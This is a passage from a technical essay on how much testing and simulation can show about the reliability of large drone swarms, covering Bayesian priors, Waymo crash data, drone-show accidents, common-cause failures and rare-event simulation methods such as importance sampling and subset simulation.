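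The method arranges the assessor's belief in the least favourable way. It puts the 90% at exactly a hundredth of the target rate $p$. It puts the other 10% just above $p$, where the car fails the requirement but is hardest to tell from one that meets it. To be 95% sure after $n$ miles without a death, the assessor needs odds of 95 to 5:

$$\frac{0.9\,e^{-0.01pn}}{0.1\,e^{-pn}} = \frac{0.95}{0.05}$$

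This gives $pn \approx 0.75$ instead of 3, so the prior belief reduces the required testing by three quarters, to about 69 million miles.

The shorter test is a weaker check on the prior belief. A car just worse than the target would have only a one in twenty chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, but an almost one in two chance of driving 69 million. If the evidence had justified a prior belief of only 50%, the 69 million miles would support 68% confidence, not 95%. Reaching 95% would then take 273 million miles, so nearly all of the reduction in mileage depends on having good reasons for the 90% prior.

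Doubt about the prior belief can also dominate the final figure. Strigini (2025) imagines an assessor who is 90% sure the chance of a mishap per mission is $10^{-7}$ but fears it might otherwise be $10^{-2}$. The average is about $10^{-3}$, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders of how wrong a safety assessment can be.

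*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) concludes that prior knowledge helps substantially if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety. It adds that machine learning rules out most of the established ways to get such reasons. For the million-agent swarm, even a well-founded 90% belief that the true failure rate is a hundredth of the limit would still leave a requirement of about 755 million swarm-hours of failure-free operation, or 86,000 years for one swarm.

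### Extending trust in stages

An operator deciding whether to fly next month does not need to know the failure rate to nine decimal places. Bishop and colleagues therefore proposed, in their 2022 paper, to calculate how much further operation the record so far can justify. The assessor states a probability that the design has no dangerous fault at all. The method makes the worst possible assumption about the failure rate if there is a fault. It then finds the longest future period that the system has a 95% chance of completing without a mishap, as a multiple of the mishap-free operation already observed:

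| Prior belief that the design has no dangerous fault | Further operation justified at 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times the past |
| 72% | 0.5 times |
| 82% | equal to the past |
| 90% | 3 times |
| 92% | 5 times |
| 93% | 10 times |

With a prior belief of 90%, 100 mishap-free swarm-hours would justify flying 300 more. If those also passed without a mishap, the operator would have 400 mishap-free hours and could fly another 1,200. Each stage carries a stated risk, and the operator never has to assume the very low failure rate it cannot yet demonstrate.

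A growing fleet uses up the permitted hours faster. Suppose past operation justifies three times as many further hours. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, the fleet will run those hours in only as much calendar time as has already passed, so a year without mishaps justifies one more year. Opening another factory shortens the period further. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, doubling production after five years cut the justified period from 7.2 years to 5.8.

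The method is recommended mainly for simple machines in controlled places, such as a heavy truck in a mine, and for the early use of more complex machines. A single mishap destroys all the confidence built up, because it proves that the design has a fault. The calculation covers only design faults, so a swarm operator would have to deal separately with broken motors and with people who fly other drones into the swarm.

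Testers can accumulate failure-free hours by flying a swarm for longer or by flying more swarms of the same kind, but not by adding agents to a swarm. A swarm ten times larger may behave differently, as the flocking simulations did. After each increase in size, testers therefore need to either justify counting the earlier hours or start again from zero.

### When a large population supplies the exposure

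A large swarm accumulates agent-hours so fast that it may seem able to prove its own safety quickly. Whether it can depends on the unit in the claim. Suppose the swarm flies for 3,000 hours, about four months, without any failure:

| Claim | Exposure | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of individual agents | 3 billion agent-hours | 10⁻⁹ per agent-hour |
| Catastrophic failures of the swarm | 3,000 swarm-hours | 10⁻³ per swarm-hour |

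The same flights would support a claim of "one failure per billion hours" for an agent but fall short by a factor of a million for the swarm. A maker who writes only "per hour" could use the bound for an agent to support a claim about the swarm. The same problem appears on a smaller scale with the underwater vehicles in the swimming pool. If none of the 116 vehicles failed in their 34 minutes, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 4.5% per agent-hour. For the whole group, it would be more than five failures an hour, which is too high to be useful.

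Agent-hours are good evidence about faults that arise separately in each agent, such as a worn bearing or a bad solder joint. All the agents have to run the same software on the same hardware, and they have to fail independently, which agents on the same flight may not do. The tests also have to cover the conditions in the claim. Three thousand hours over a calm desert would be weak evidence of reliability on a windy coast, however many drones flew.

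### What driverless cars have demonstrated

Waymo's driverless taxis show how much of this evidence a large fleet can gather. Waymo reports about 271 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. Over that distance, it reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. This implies about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. With 3 crashes, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 2.9 per 100 million miles, far below the human rate of about 21.

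Less serious crashes are common enough to measure directly. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with any injury, a reduction of 82%, which implies that about 185 happened. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent body, examined about 50 million of the miles for crashes that a driver would normally report to the police. It found 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

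The average combines very different results from different places. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. A swarm's record in one place could likewise be a poor guide to its record elsewhere.

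Deaths are much harder to assess. With no deaths, 271 million miles would give a bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles, which only just matches the human average. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes one death in the federal reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was then hit by another car, whose driver fled. If this death is counted and there were no others, the bound rises to about 1.7. Whether it should count depends on how the claim defines a failure.

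These miles also came from more than one version of the software. Waymo's published total grew by about 50 million miles in the last quarter it covers, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). A version that ran for one month of that quarter would have covered about 17 million miles, which, with no deaths, would bound the death rate at 18 per 100 million miles. Zhao and colleagues used growth models to study how often human drivers had to take over from Waymo's test cars during 51 months of updates. A trend in these takeovers can suggest that the software is improving, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that each version still needs some road testing.

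At an average of 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours. If a kind of event never happened in that time, the upper bound on its rate is about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. Reaching $10^{-9}$ would take about 75 billion miles without such an event. Even this large fleet has driven nearly 300 times too few miles to support the rate in the invented claim, and an hour of driving by one car is much easier to collect than an hour of operation by a million-agent swarm.

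### Rates that testing can establish

Butler and Finelli's argument applies to failure rates below $10^{-7}$ per hour, which they call "ultrareliability". They describe rates between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-7}$ as moderate, and tests can demonstrate rates in at least part of that range. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should measure software reliability where they can, even if the result is accurate only to within a factor of ten.

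He gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. A system fails if a mechanical part fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The mechanical part's failure rate is $10^{-5}$ and the backup's is $10^{-2}$. Engineers who assume that the program practically never fails will spend their money on the mechanical part. But if tests can justify only a failure rate of $10^{-2}$ for the program, the program and its backup contribute $10^{-4}$, ten times as much as the mechanical part, and the money should be spent on them instead.

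Claims about the failure rate per decision are the easiest to test. If the tests reflect real use, about 4.6 million tests without a failure support a claim of at most one failure per million decisions, at 99% confidence. Ashmore's group ran 320 tests per second on each processor core, and at that rate a 32-core computer could finish in under eight minutes. If the software has few enough possible inputs, testers can try all of them. For example, three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags have about 134 million combinations, which the same computer could test within a day.

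But testing is this fast only if wrong answers can be recognised automatically and the software doesn't have to run in real time. For a claim of $10^{-6}$ per hour, the 4.6 million tests become 4.6 million hours, which Ashmore thinks is barely plausible. The most promising candidates in a swarm are therefore small components that make separate decisions, such as a monitor that determines whether a drone continues or swerves.

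The logs of such tests should record the type of each failure. A monitor can trigger a swerve when there is no danger or miss a real danger, and only the second directly threatens a collision. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that assessors using logs without this distinction can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious.

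Littlewood calculates that 99% confidence that the chance of failure is at most $10^{-4}$ per demand requires about 46,000 demands without a failure. Nuclear engineers ran such a test on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in Britain. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation regulators accept evidence that the developers followed good practice instead of requiring statistical proof that design faults are rare enough.

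Littlewood also suggests a way to combine moderate figures into a stronger one. Suppose a complex safety system fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that its much simpler backup contains any fault. If these are independent, the chance that both systems fail is at most $10^{-6}$ per demand. Independence is more plausible here than between the failures of two complex programs, because the 1% is the chance that the backup has a fault, not the chance that it fails on a given demand. This approach might suit a swarm whose agents each carry a simple collision monitor. However, Bishop and colleagues warn that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness without considering the particular vehicle it protects.

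Ten identical swarms flying day and night for a year would collect about 88,000 swarm-hours. If they had no catastrophe and no software change, the bound for the swarm as a whole would be about $3.4 \times 10^{-5}$ per swarm-hour. Even with such an unusually large test programme, the bound would be 34,000 times weaker than the invented claim.

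## Allowing for failures that strike many agents at once

Agent-hours without a failure support a claim about individual agents only if the agents fail independently. If one gust, software fault or wrong setting can bring down hundreds of agents together (a common-cause failure), a flight of 500 agents provides much less evidence than 500 separate flights. Three accidents at drone shows since 2023 appear to be common-cause failures.

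### Three accidents at drone shows

All three accidents involved scripted fleets, not swarms, though the evidence for the Sydney accident is indirect. Tomlin (2026) writes in *Drone Shows Look Simple. They Are Not* that drones in such shows generally follow pre-programmed paths. The accidents therefore can't show how well a swarm's local rules would work in the same conditions, but they show how many aircraft a single cause can affect.

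The largest loss happened on 14 July 2023 over Victoria Harbour in Docklands, Melbourne. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) reconstructs it from a recording of the control station's screen. The night before, the crew planned to test the show with ten of the 500 drones, mainly to look for radio interference. The wind was well above the drones' limit of 8 metres per second, so the crew only had the ten hover at 10 metres. The drones passed this test, but it provided no evidence about the wind at 126 metres, the show's maximum height.

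On the evening itself, the crew measured winds of 5.5 to 7 metres per second at ground level, apart from a momentary gust of 15. The pilot pointed out that nobody had checked the wind at show height, but the crew took no reading there. The show then went wrong within two and a half minutes:

- **18:30:15.** The pilot gives the launch command. Fifteen seconds after the first drones take off, the control station shows errors for 45 of them, indicating that they are out of position. Another 78 follow in the next 30 seconds.
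- **18:31:11.** The fleet starts to move out over the harbour. Within 30 seconds, more than half of the drones show errors.
- **18:31:48.** The pilot orders the drones to hold their positions. An attempt five seconds earlier had failed because the pilot had not selected any drones. At about the same time, several drones report autopilot failures.
- **18:32:30 to 18:32:50.** The control station loses contact with almost 400 drones.

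427 of the 500 drones fell into the water. The wind had passed the limit within ten seconds of the first reading from the air, and later rose to more than twice that. The control station displayed the wind speed but had no alarm for it, and the crew did not know about the display.

The drones had no sensors for avoiding each other. Their paths came within about 1.5 metres of one another, so avoiding collisions depended on every drone being in the right place at the right time. Because they all had the same wind limit, the wind could push many of them off their paths at once.

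The safeguards suited single failures better than mass failures. The pilot could order drones to return to the launch site, but the investigators note that recalling the whole fleet would probably have caused many collisions. The pilot had never seen more than one autopilot failure at a time, and that evening there were up to ten. The exclusion zone, which keeps spectators away from falling drones, extended 47 to 54 metres. The operator sized it by assuming wind no stronger than the drones' limit. The investigators calculated that in wind of twice that limit, the zone would have needed to extend more than 100 metres. A safety case could not simply multiply the chance that the fleet fails by the chance that the zone is too small, because strong wind makes both more likely.

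On 25 May 2026, 83 of about 1,000 drones flying in Sydney fell into the harbour and six more landed on nearby ground and structures, according to The Nightly's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (2026). Nobody was hurt. SkyMagic, the operator, blamed an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency", according to Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*. SkyMagic said this made the drones' positions less accurate and that some responded with failsafe landings.

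According to DroneXL (2026), the failsafe worked as designed, but drones that land straight down during a show over water end up in the harbour. SkyMagic had tested the drones, rehearsed the show and done pre-flight checks, according to Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (2026) expected to complete its investigation in the last quarter of the year. No final report seems to have appeared by early December, so the radio explanation still comes only from the operator.

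Drones collided during take-off at a 500-drone show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024. The NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, published its final report on 15 September 2026. According to WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), the agency found that the centre of the show was about 5 metres from where it should have been and that its heading was about 7 degrees off. Drones received the wrong flight paths, crossed each other's paths and collided. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the drones. Weather played no part in the accident, as the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* records a wind of only about 3 metres per second.

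These errors also moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators and left the geofence, the boundary at which a stray drone has to turn back or stop, too close to them. So the mistakes that caused the collisions also weakened the protection against them. One drone fell after an impact and hit a seven-year-old boy at about 72 kilometres per hour, and he needed open-heart surgery. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the pilot lost control of 43 drones but let the others finish the show, believing that stopping it might create further hazards. The operator now requires two certified pilots, locked flight settings and an independent check of the show's parameters.

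### What independence would predict

The standard model for a system with spare parts is called "k out of n". The swarm has $n$ agents, needs at least $k$ of them, and each agent survives the flight with probability $r$, independently of the others. The swarm's chance of success is then

$$R = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, r^i (1-r)^{n-i}.$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $i$ agents survive. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, applied this formula to the beacon-seeking robots described earlier. Each robot can detect whether the beacon's light reaches it, but not where the light comes from. Robots in the light keep slightly farther from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference moves the group towards the beacon. The effect needs at least five robots, so $k$ is 5.

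Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, a figure from a two-year study of 13 other robots. A group of ten then has a 99.5% chance of still having at least five working robots after 100 minutes, but only a 29% chance after eight hours. Doubling the group to 20 would raise the chance after eight hours to 91%. If this model were right, a manufacturer could achieve almost any level of reliability by adding robots.

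The same reasoning would rule out an accident like the one at Docklands. If each of 500 drones had a 0.1% chance of failing during a flight, independently of the others, ten or more would fail in about one flight in six billion.

### How broken agents can hold back a swarm

Larger swarms can be less reliable even when failures have no shared cause. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2006) examined how one robot in a wirelessly connected swarm could fail and how each failure would affect the group. They found that losing a whole robot was less serious than losing only its motors, because a dead robot is just an obstacle, while one that has lost only its motors can hold the swarm in place.

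Bjerknes and Winfield measured this effect with ten robots, running each case ten times:

| Failure | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with only its motors failed | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with only their motors failed | 1,279 seconds |

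In the last case, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, and up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones. These results led to the 10% limit on simultaneous motor failures. With this limit, $k$ in the k-out-of-n model is $0.9n$ instead of 5, so adding robots raises the number that must work.

Larger swarms also need longer to escape. The width of the swarm grows with $\sqrt{n}$, while its speed falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. To leave a broken robot behind, the swarm has to move half its own width on average, so the time required is

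$$t = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}D\sqrt{n}}{C/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{D}{2C}\,n,$$

where $D$ and $C$ are constants for the particular swarm. Putting this time, at 88 seconds per robot, and the 10% limit into the k-out-of-n formula gives the chance that the swarm stays within the limit during one escape:

| Robots | Time to escape | Chance of staying within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 89% |
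| 40 | 59 minutes | 51% |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | below 0.1% |

With more reliable robots, the problem still appears, but in larger swarms. If the robots ran for 24 hours on average before failing, a swarm could have up to 70 robots, instead of 20, and still be about 90% reliable.

The exact numbers are uncertain because all the measurements come from groups of ten and the 10% limit is a cautious guess. A swarm whose robots can each do the job alone would also be affected much less than one that depends on teamwork. But Bjerknes and Winfield seem right to argue that a single counterexample is enough to refute the common assumption that swarms are automatically robust and scalable.

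They recommend giving robots a way to detect and deal with faulty neighbours, similar to an immune system. Many faults develop gradually, so *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes resolving them before they hinder the swarm. In almost all cases tested, this worked at least as well as reacting to faults after they appeared. It might also help when the shared cause of failure is wear, because agents that enter service together and fly the same hours could wear out at about the same time.

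### How many independent observations a flight is worth

Bjerknes and Winfield's model still assumes that robots break down independently. To allow for shared causes, an assessor can use the correlation $\rho$ between the failures of two agents on the same flight. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the agents always fail or survive together. A flight of $n$ agents then gives as precise an estimate of the failure rate as this many independent agents:

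$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Statisticians call this the effective sample size. With 500 agents and a correlation of 0.1, it is 500/50.9, or about ten.

| Correlation | Effective sample, 500 agents | Effective sample, 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 334 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 83 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

As the swarm grows, the effective sample size approaches $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between agents' failures. At a correlation of 0.1, a flight of a million agents gives barely more evidence than a flight of 500, since both are equivalent to about 10 independent agents.

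A correlation of 0.1 between agents' failures is a strong dependence when failures are rare. Suppose each agent fails on 0.1% of flights. If one agent has failed, a given other agent on the same flight has about a 10% chance of failing too, which is a hundred times the usual rate.

The formula works best when testers have seen enough failures to estimate the correlation. If they have seen none, they can't estimate it, and assuming too low a value would make the evidence look stronger than it is. It is then safer to count each flight as one trial. A hundred flights of 500 agents without a failure amount to 50,000 agent-flights, but if only the flights are independent, the zero-failure bound is 3% per flight.

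### Putting shared causes into the model

The simplest way to include shared causes is the beta-factor model, which engineers use for equipment with backups. It divides the failure rate $\lambda$ of each unit into two parts:

$$\lambda = \underbrace{(1-\beta)\lambda}_{\text{units fail separately}} + \underbrace{\beta\lambda}_{\text{all units fail together}}$$

Suppose a drone has two position sensors, each of which fails on one flight in 1,000, and the drone crashes only if both fail. If the sensors failed independently, both would fail on one flight in a million. With a $\beta$ of 5%, a shared cause disables both on one flight in 20,000, which makes a crash about 50 times as likely.

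Adding spare agents cannot reduce a swarm's failure rate below $\beta\lambda$. If each agent of the million-agent swarm fails at a rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour and $\beta$ is 1%, the whole swarm fails together at a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, which uses up the entire limit in the invented claim. To show that the swarm meets the limit, the maker would have to show that fewer than one in a hundred agent failures has a shared cause. The only direct evidence for this would come from mass failures, which the swarm is supposed not to have.

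The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every unit. The wind at Docklands brought down 85% of the fleet, and whatever happened in Sydney brought down about 9%. A mixture of good and bad flights is more realistic. Suppose 1% of flights meet bad conditions that fell 40% of the agents, and on all other flights each agent has a 0.1% chance of failing. The average chance of failure is then

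$$0.01 \times 0.4 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.005.$$

The table compares this mixture with independent failures at the same average rate, for a swarm of 500:

| | Independent failures | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents lost per flight | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Flights without any loss | 8% | 60% |
| Flights that lose ten or more agents | 0.03% | 1% |
| Flights that lose 100 or more agents | practically none | 1% |

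The swarm with the shared cause looks better on most days. More than half of its flights lose no agents, although bad conditions account for 80% of its losses over time. The correlation between two agents is about 0.32, so each flight gives only about as much information as three independent observations.

A tester who runs 100 flights has a 37% chance of never meeting the bad conditions. In that case, the tester would see about 50 failures in 50,000 agent-flights. Treating the agent-flights as independent gives a 95% upper bound of 0.13% on the failure rate, about a quarter of the true average. Counting whole flights instead leads to a sounder conclusion. If no flight in 100 has lost ten or more agents, the 95% upper bound on the chance of such a flight is 3%, which is consistent with the true value of 1%.

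Adding more agents would not help either. In a swarm of a million, the same conditions would bring down about 400,000 agents, so a swarm designed to tolerate losing a tenth of its members would still fail on one flight in 100.

### Identical software and learned controllers

Agents that run the same program share its faults, so any situation that makes one agent fail will make every other agent in the same situation fail too. Differences in position and timing provide some protection because the agents rarely receive exactly the same inputs, but they don't protect against a fault triggered by something all agents share, such as the date or a message to the whole swarm.

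Running several different programs in the same swarm would only partly solve this, because separately written programs often fail together. Knight and Leveson reported evidence of this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and most of the rest gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 test cases, about ten times as many cases as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

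The programmers had not copied from each other, and their mistakes often differed in detail. The programs failed together because some inputs were harder to handle correctly. Using different programs can still be worthwhile, since most of these programs worked on most of the cases where others failed.

Machine learning may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how more than 350 language models answered multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more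 capable.

These percentages come from language models answering exam questions, so they are weak evidence about swarm controllers. The concern still applies, because controllers that learned from the same simulator or flight data could share the same gaps. If the simulator never produced a certain kind of gust, for example, none of the controllers would have practised flying in it. A maker who relies on two learned controllers to back each other up should therefore measure how often they fail on the same cases.

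### Testing for dependence

Testers can look for dependence between failures by deliberately varying shared conditions such as wind, satellite reception, radio traffic, temperature, battery batch and software version. Ordinary test flights tend to keep most of these fixed, since crews prefer good weather and use the same equipment every day. Varying some conditions within a flight also helps. If half the agents run the old software and half the new, and nearly all the failures occur in one half, the software is the likely cause. If the failures are spread over both halves, a cause that affects the whole flight, such as wind, is more likely.

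Deliberately varying the conditions also takes far fewer flights than waiting for bad ones to occur. In the mixture above, it would take about 300 ordinary flights to have a 95% chance of meeting the bad conditions at least once. A few flights in those conditions, over an empty area, would show that they bring down roughly 40% of the agents. If wind causes the bad conditions, weather records could then show that they occur 1% of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives a much better estimate than either the good flights or the bad ones alone.

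Testers have to inject some shared causes of failure themselves. The fleet at Docklands relied on a single ground station to reduce the error in satellite positions from several metres to centimetres. Losing these corrections could affect every drone at once, and the drones' paths were only 1.5 metres apart, so a test should switch the corrections off for the whole fleet. Other useful faults to inject are a wrong show position like the one in Orlando, an update that reaches only some of the agents, and a command that reaches every agent late. The first trials should be in simulation, then with a few widely spaced agents. Interference by an attacker needs its own tests.

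Each injected fault should last long enough to trigger the failsafes in many agents at once, because some problems don't appear when agents are tested one at a time. Returning to the launch site is a sensible response for one drone, but 500 drones returning at once may collide. Landing straight down is safe only if there is room below for all of them.

Finally, the results should list the losses flight by flight. Suppose 20 flights of 500 agents lose 50 agents in total: nine flights lose none, ten lose one each, and one loses 40. The average is 2.5 per flight, and if failures were independent, the variance would also be about 2.5. The actual variance is 78, about 31 times as large. This ratio estimates $1+(n-1)\rho$, where $n$ is the number of agents per flight and $\rho$ is the correlation between failures in the same flight, so $\rho$ is about 0.06. The 10,000 agent-flights therefore provide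 only about as much information as 320 independent observations, or 16 per flight. This figure is rough because it depends almost entirely on one bad flight.

A ratio close to 1 is reassuring only for the conditions in which the flights took place. Twenty flights on calm days at one site would probably produce such a ratio whether or not the swarm could survive a gale. The report should also give the number of days, sites, crews and software versions, because a single cause may affect every flight that shares one of these.

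## Estimating rare failures by simulation

A maker can't fly a million-agent swarm for three billion hours, but could try to simulate it. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, and testers can choose weather too dangerous for real flights. However, repeating random simulated flights is still too slow to measure a failure rate of $10^{-9}$. Engineers therefore use rare-event simulation, which steers the runs towards failures and then corrects for that steering to estimate the true probability of failure in the model.

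### The cost of plain simulation

Plain random simulation goes by the name of the Monte Carlo method. For each run, a program draws the random inputs (gusts, positioning errors, lost messages) from realistic distributions, simulates the flight and records whether the swarm failed. The share of failed runs is the estimate. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, gives its typical error, as a fraction of the true probability $p$, for $N$ runs:

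$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

For an error of 10%, $Np$ has to be about 100, which means seeing about 100 failures. With $p = 10^{-9}$, that takes $10^{11}$ runs. If each run covers an hour of flight and takes one second to compute, a single computer would need about 3,200 years.

Showing only that $p$ is below $10^{-9}$ takes fewer runs. By the zero-failure bound, three billion runs without a failure are enough, and 1,000 computers could finish them in five weeks if each run took one second. But a detailed simulation of a million agents would probably take much longer than a second.

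The error depends only on $N$ and $p$, not on how many random inputs the model has. This makes plain simulation robust, and Zuev notes that engineers often use it to check faster methods.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation, then weights each one to correct for this. Suppose severe gusts occur on one flight in 1,000, and a tester simulates them on half of all flights. Severe gusts are then 500 times too common, so a failure in one counts as 1/500 of a failure. Flights without severe gusts are about half as common as they should be, so a failure on one of those flights counts as almost two.

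The general method has five steps:

1. Write down $p(x)$, the probability density of all the random inputs $x$ of a flight.
2. Choose another density $q(x)$ that makes failures more common. Any input that can lead to a failure must remain possible.
3. Draw $N$ sets of inputs from $q$ and simulate a flight with each.
4. Give each failed flight the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, called the likelihood ratio. Flights without a failure count as zero.
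5. Add up the weights and divide by $N$.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the result as

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ leads to failure}\}.$$

This can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a swarm fails if a single normally distributed gust is more than six standard deviations above average, which happens with a probability of about $10^{-9}$. If the tester centres the distribution on the failure limit, half of the runs fail, and a run exactly at the limit has a weight of about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$. About 700 runs are then enough to estimate the failure probability with an error of 10%.

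Unlike the tester in this example, testers usually don't know where the failures are, so they have to build $q$ from simulation results. The cross-entropy method does this by repeatedly simulating a batch of flights and fitting a new $q$ to those closest to failure. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tested a version of this method on a problem with a failure probability of $3.8 \times 10^{-8}$ and between 2 and 20 random inputs.

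A swarm has far more inputs than that, and every input whose distribution the tester changes multiplies the weight by another random factor. Suppose a failure depends on the gust at one agent, but the tester strengthens the gusts at all agents by a tenth of a standard deviation. The other agents' gusts then add noise to the weights and nothing else. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of runs needed is roughly $e^D$, where $D$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two distributions differ. Each irrelevant gust adds 0.005 to $D$:

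| Irrelevant gusts | Runs needed, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10²¹ |

Longer flights have the same effect because each moment adds new random inputs. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) reports that the effective sample size falls rapidly with both the length of the simulation and the number of variables. In *Efficient Bayesian inference for two-stage models in environmental epidemiology* (2025), an example from another field, one weight out of 1,000 made up over 40% of the total, so the 1,000 samples were worth at most about six equally weighted ones.

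A tester can spot this problem by looking at the weights, but will find it harder to notice that $q$ has made one kind of failure common and left another rare. Most batches will then contain no failures of the neglected kind, so the weights will look normal and the estimate will be too low. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) explains that $q$ has to cover the most likely point of every separate failure region, because covering only the most likely point overall does not control the error.

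### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, a form of splitting, does not use weights. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced it in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) to estimate how likely buildings and bridges are to fail in earthquakes. It expresses one very small probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities, much as the chance of ten heads in a row is the product of ten halves.

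The method needs a score that measures how close each flight came to failure. If failure means that two agents collide, the score could be the smallest separation between any two agents during the flight. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 random flights and sort them by smallest separation.
2. Keep the 100 flights with the smallest separations. If these are all below 4 metres, say, then about 10% of flights come that close, and 4 metres becomes the first threshold.
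3. Start from each of the 100 flights and change its random inputs slightly. Accept a change that makes an input more likely. If a change makes an input less likely, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old.
4. Simulate the changed flight. If its smallest separation is still below the threshold, add it to the list. Otherwise, add another copy of the flight it came from. Nine such steps from each of the 100 flights bring the total back to 1,000.
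5. Sort the new list, set a stricter threshold and repeat, until at least 100 of the 1,000 flights contain a collision.

If $L$ is the number of thresholds and $n_F$ of the last $n$ flights failed, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = 0.1^{L} \times \frac{n_F}{n}.$$

With eight thresholds and 100 collisions among the last 1,000 flights, the estimate is the product of nine factors of 0.1, or $10^{-9}$. The first stage takes 1,000 runs and each of the other eight takes 900, or 8,200 in total. Zuev used one more stage on a test problem with a true probability of $10^{-10}$, and his 9,100 runs gave an estimate of $1.58 \times 10^{-10}$. He also applied the method to a problem with 1,000 random inputs, far more than the 20 in the cross-entropy test.

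The choice of 0.1 is not critical. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (Zuev, Beck and colleagues, 2011) showed that any value from 0.1 to 0.3 is about equally efficient.

If all the flights in a stage were independent, each factor would have an error of $\sqrt{0.9/100}$, or about 9.5%, and nine factors with independent errors would give a total error of about 28%. Plain simulation would need about 12 billion runs to match that. But 28% is the best case, because the flights after the first stage are variations on 100 earlier ones and so carry less information than independent flights. The errors of different stages can also be correlated. If all nine errors were in the same direction, even errors of 9.5% would add up to about 85%.

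The errors are also skewed. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, repeated one estimate 500 times and found that the results were far from normally distributed, although their logarithms were close to a normal distribution. A report should therefore express the error as a factor, such as "within a factor of two", rather than as plus or minus a percentage.

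### How subset simulation misses a kind of failure

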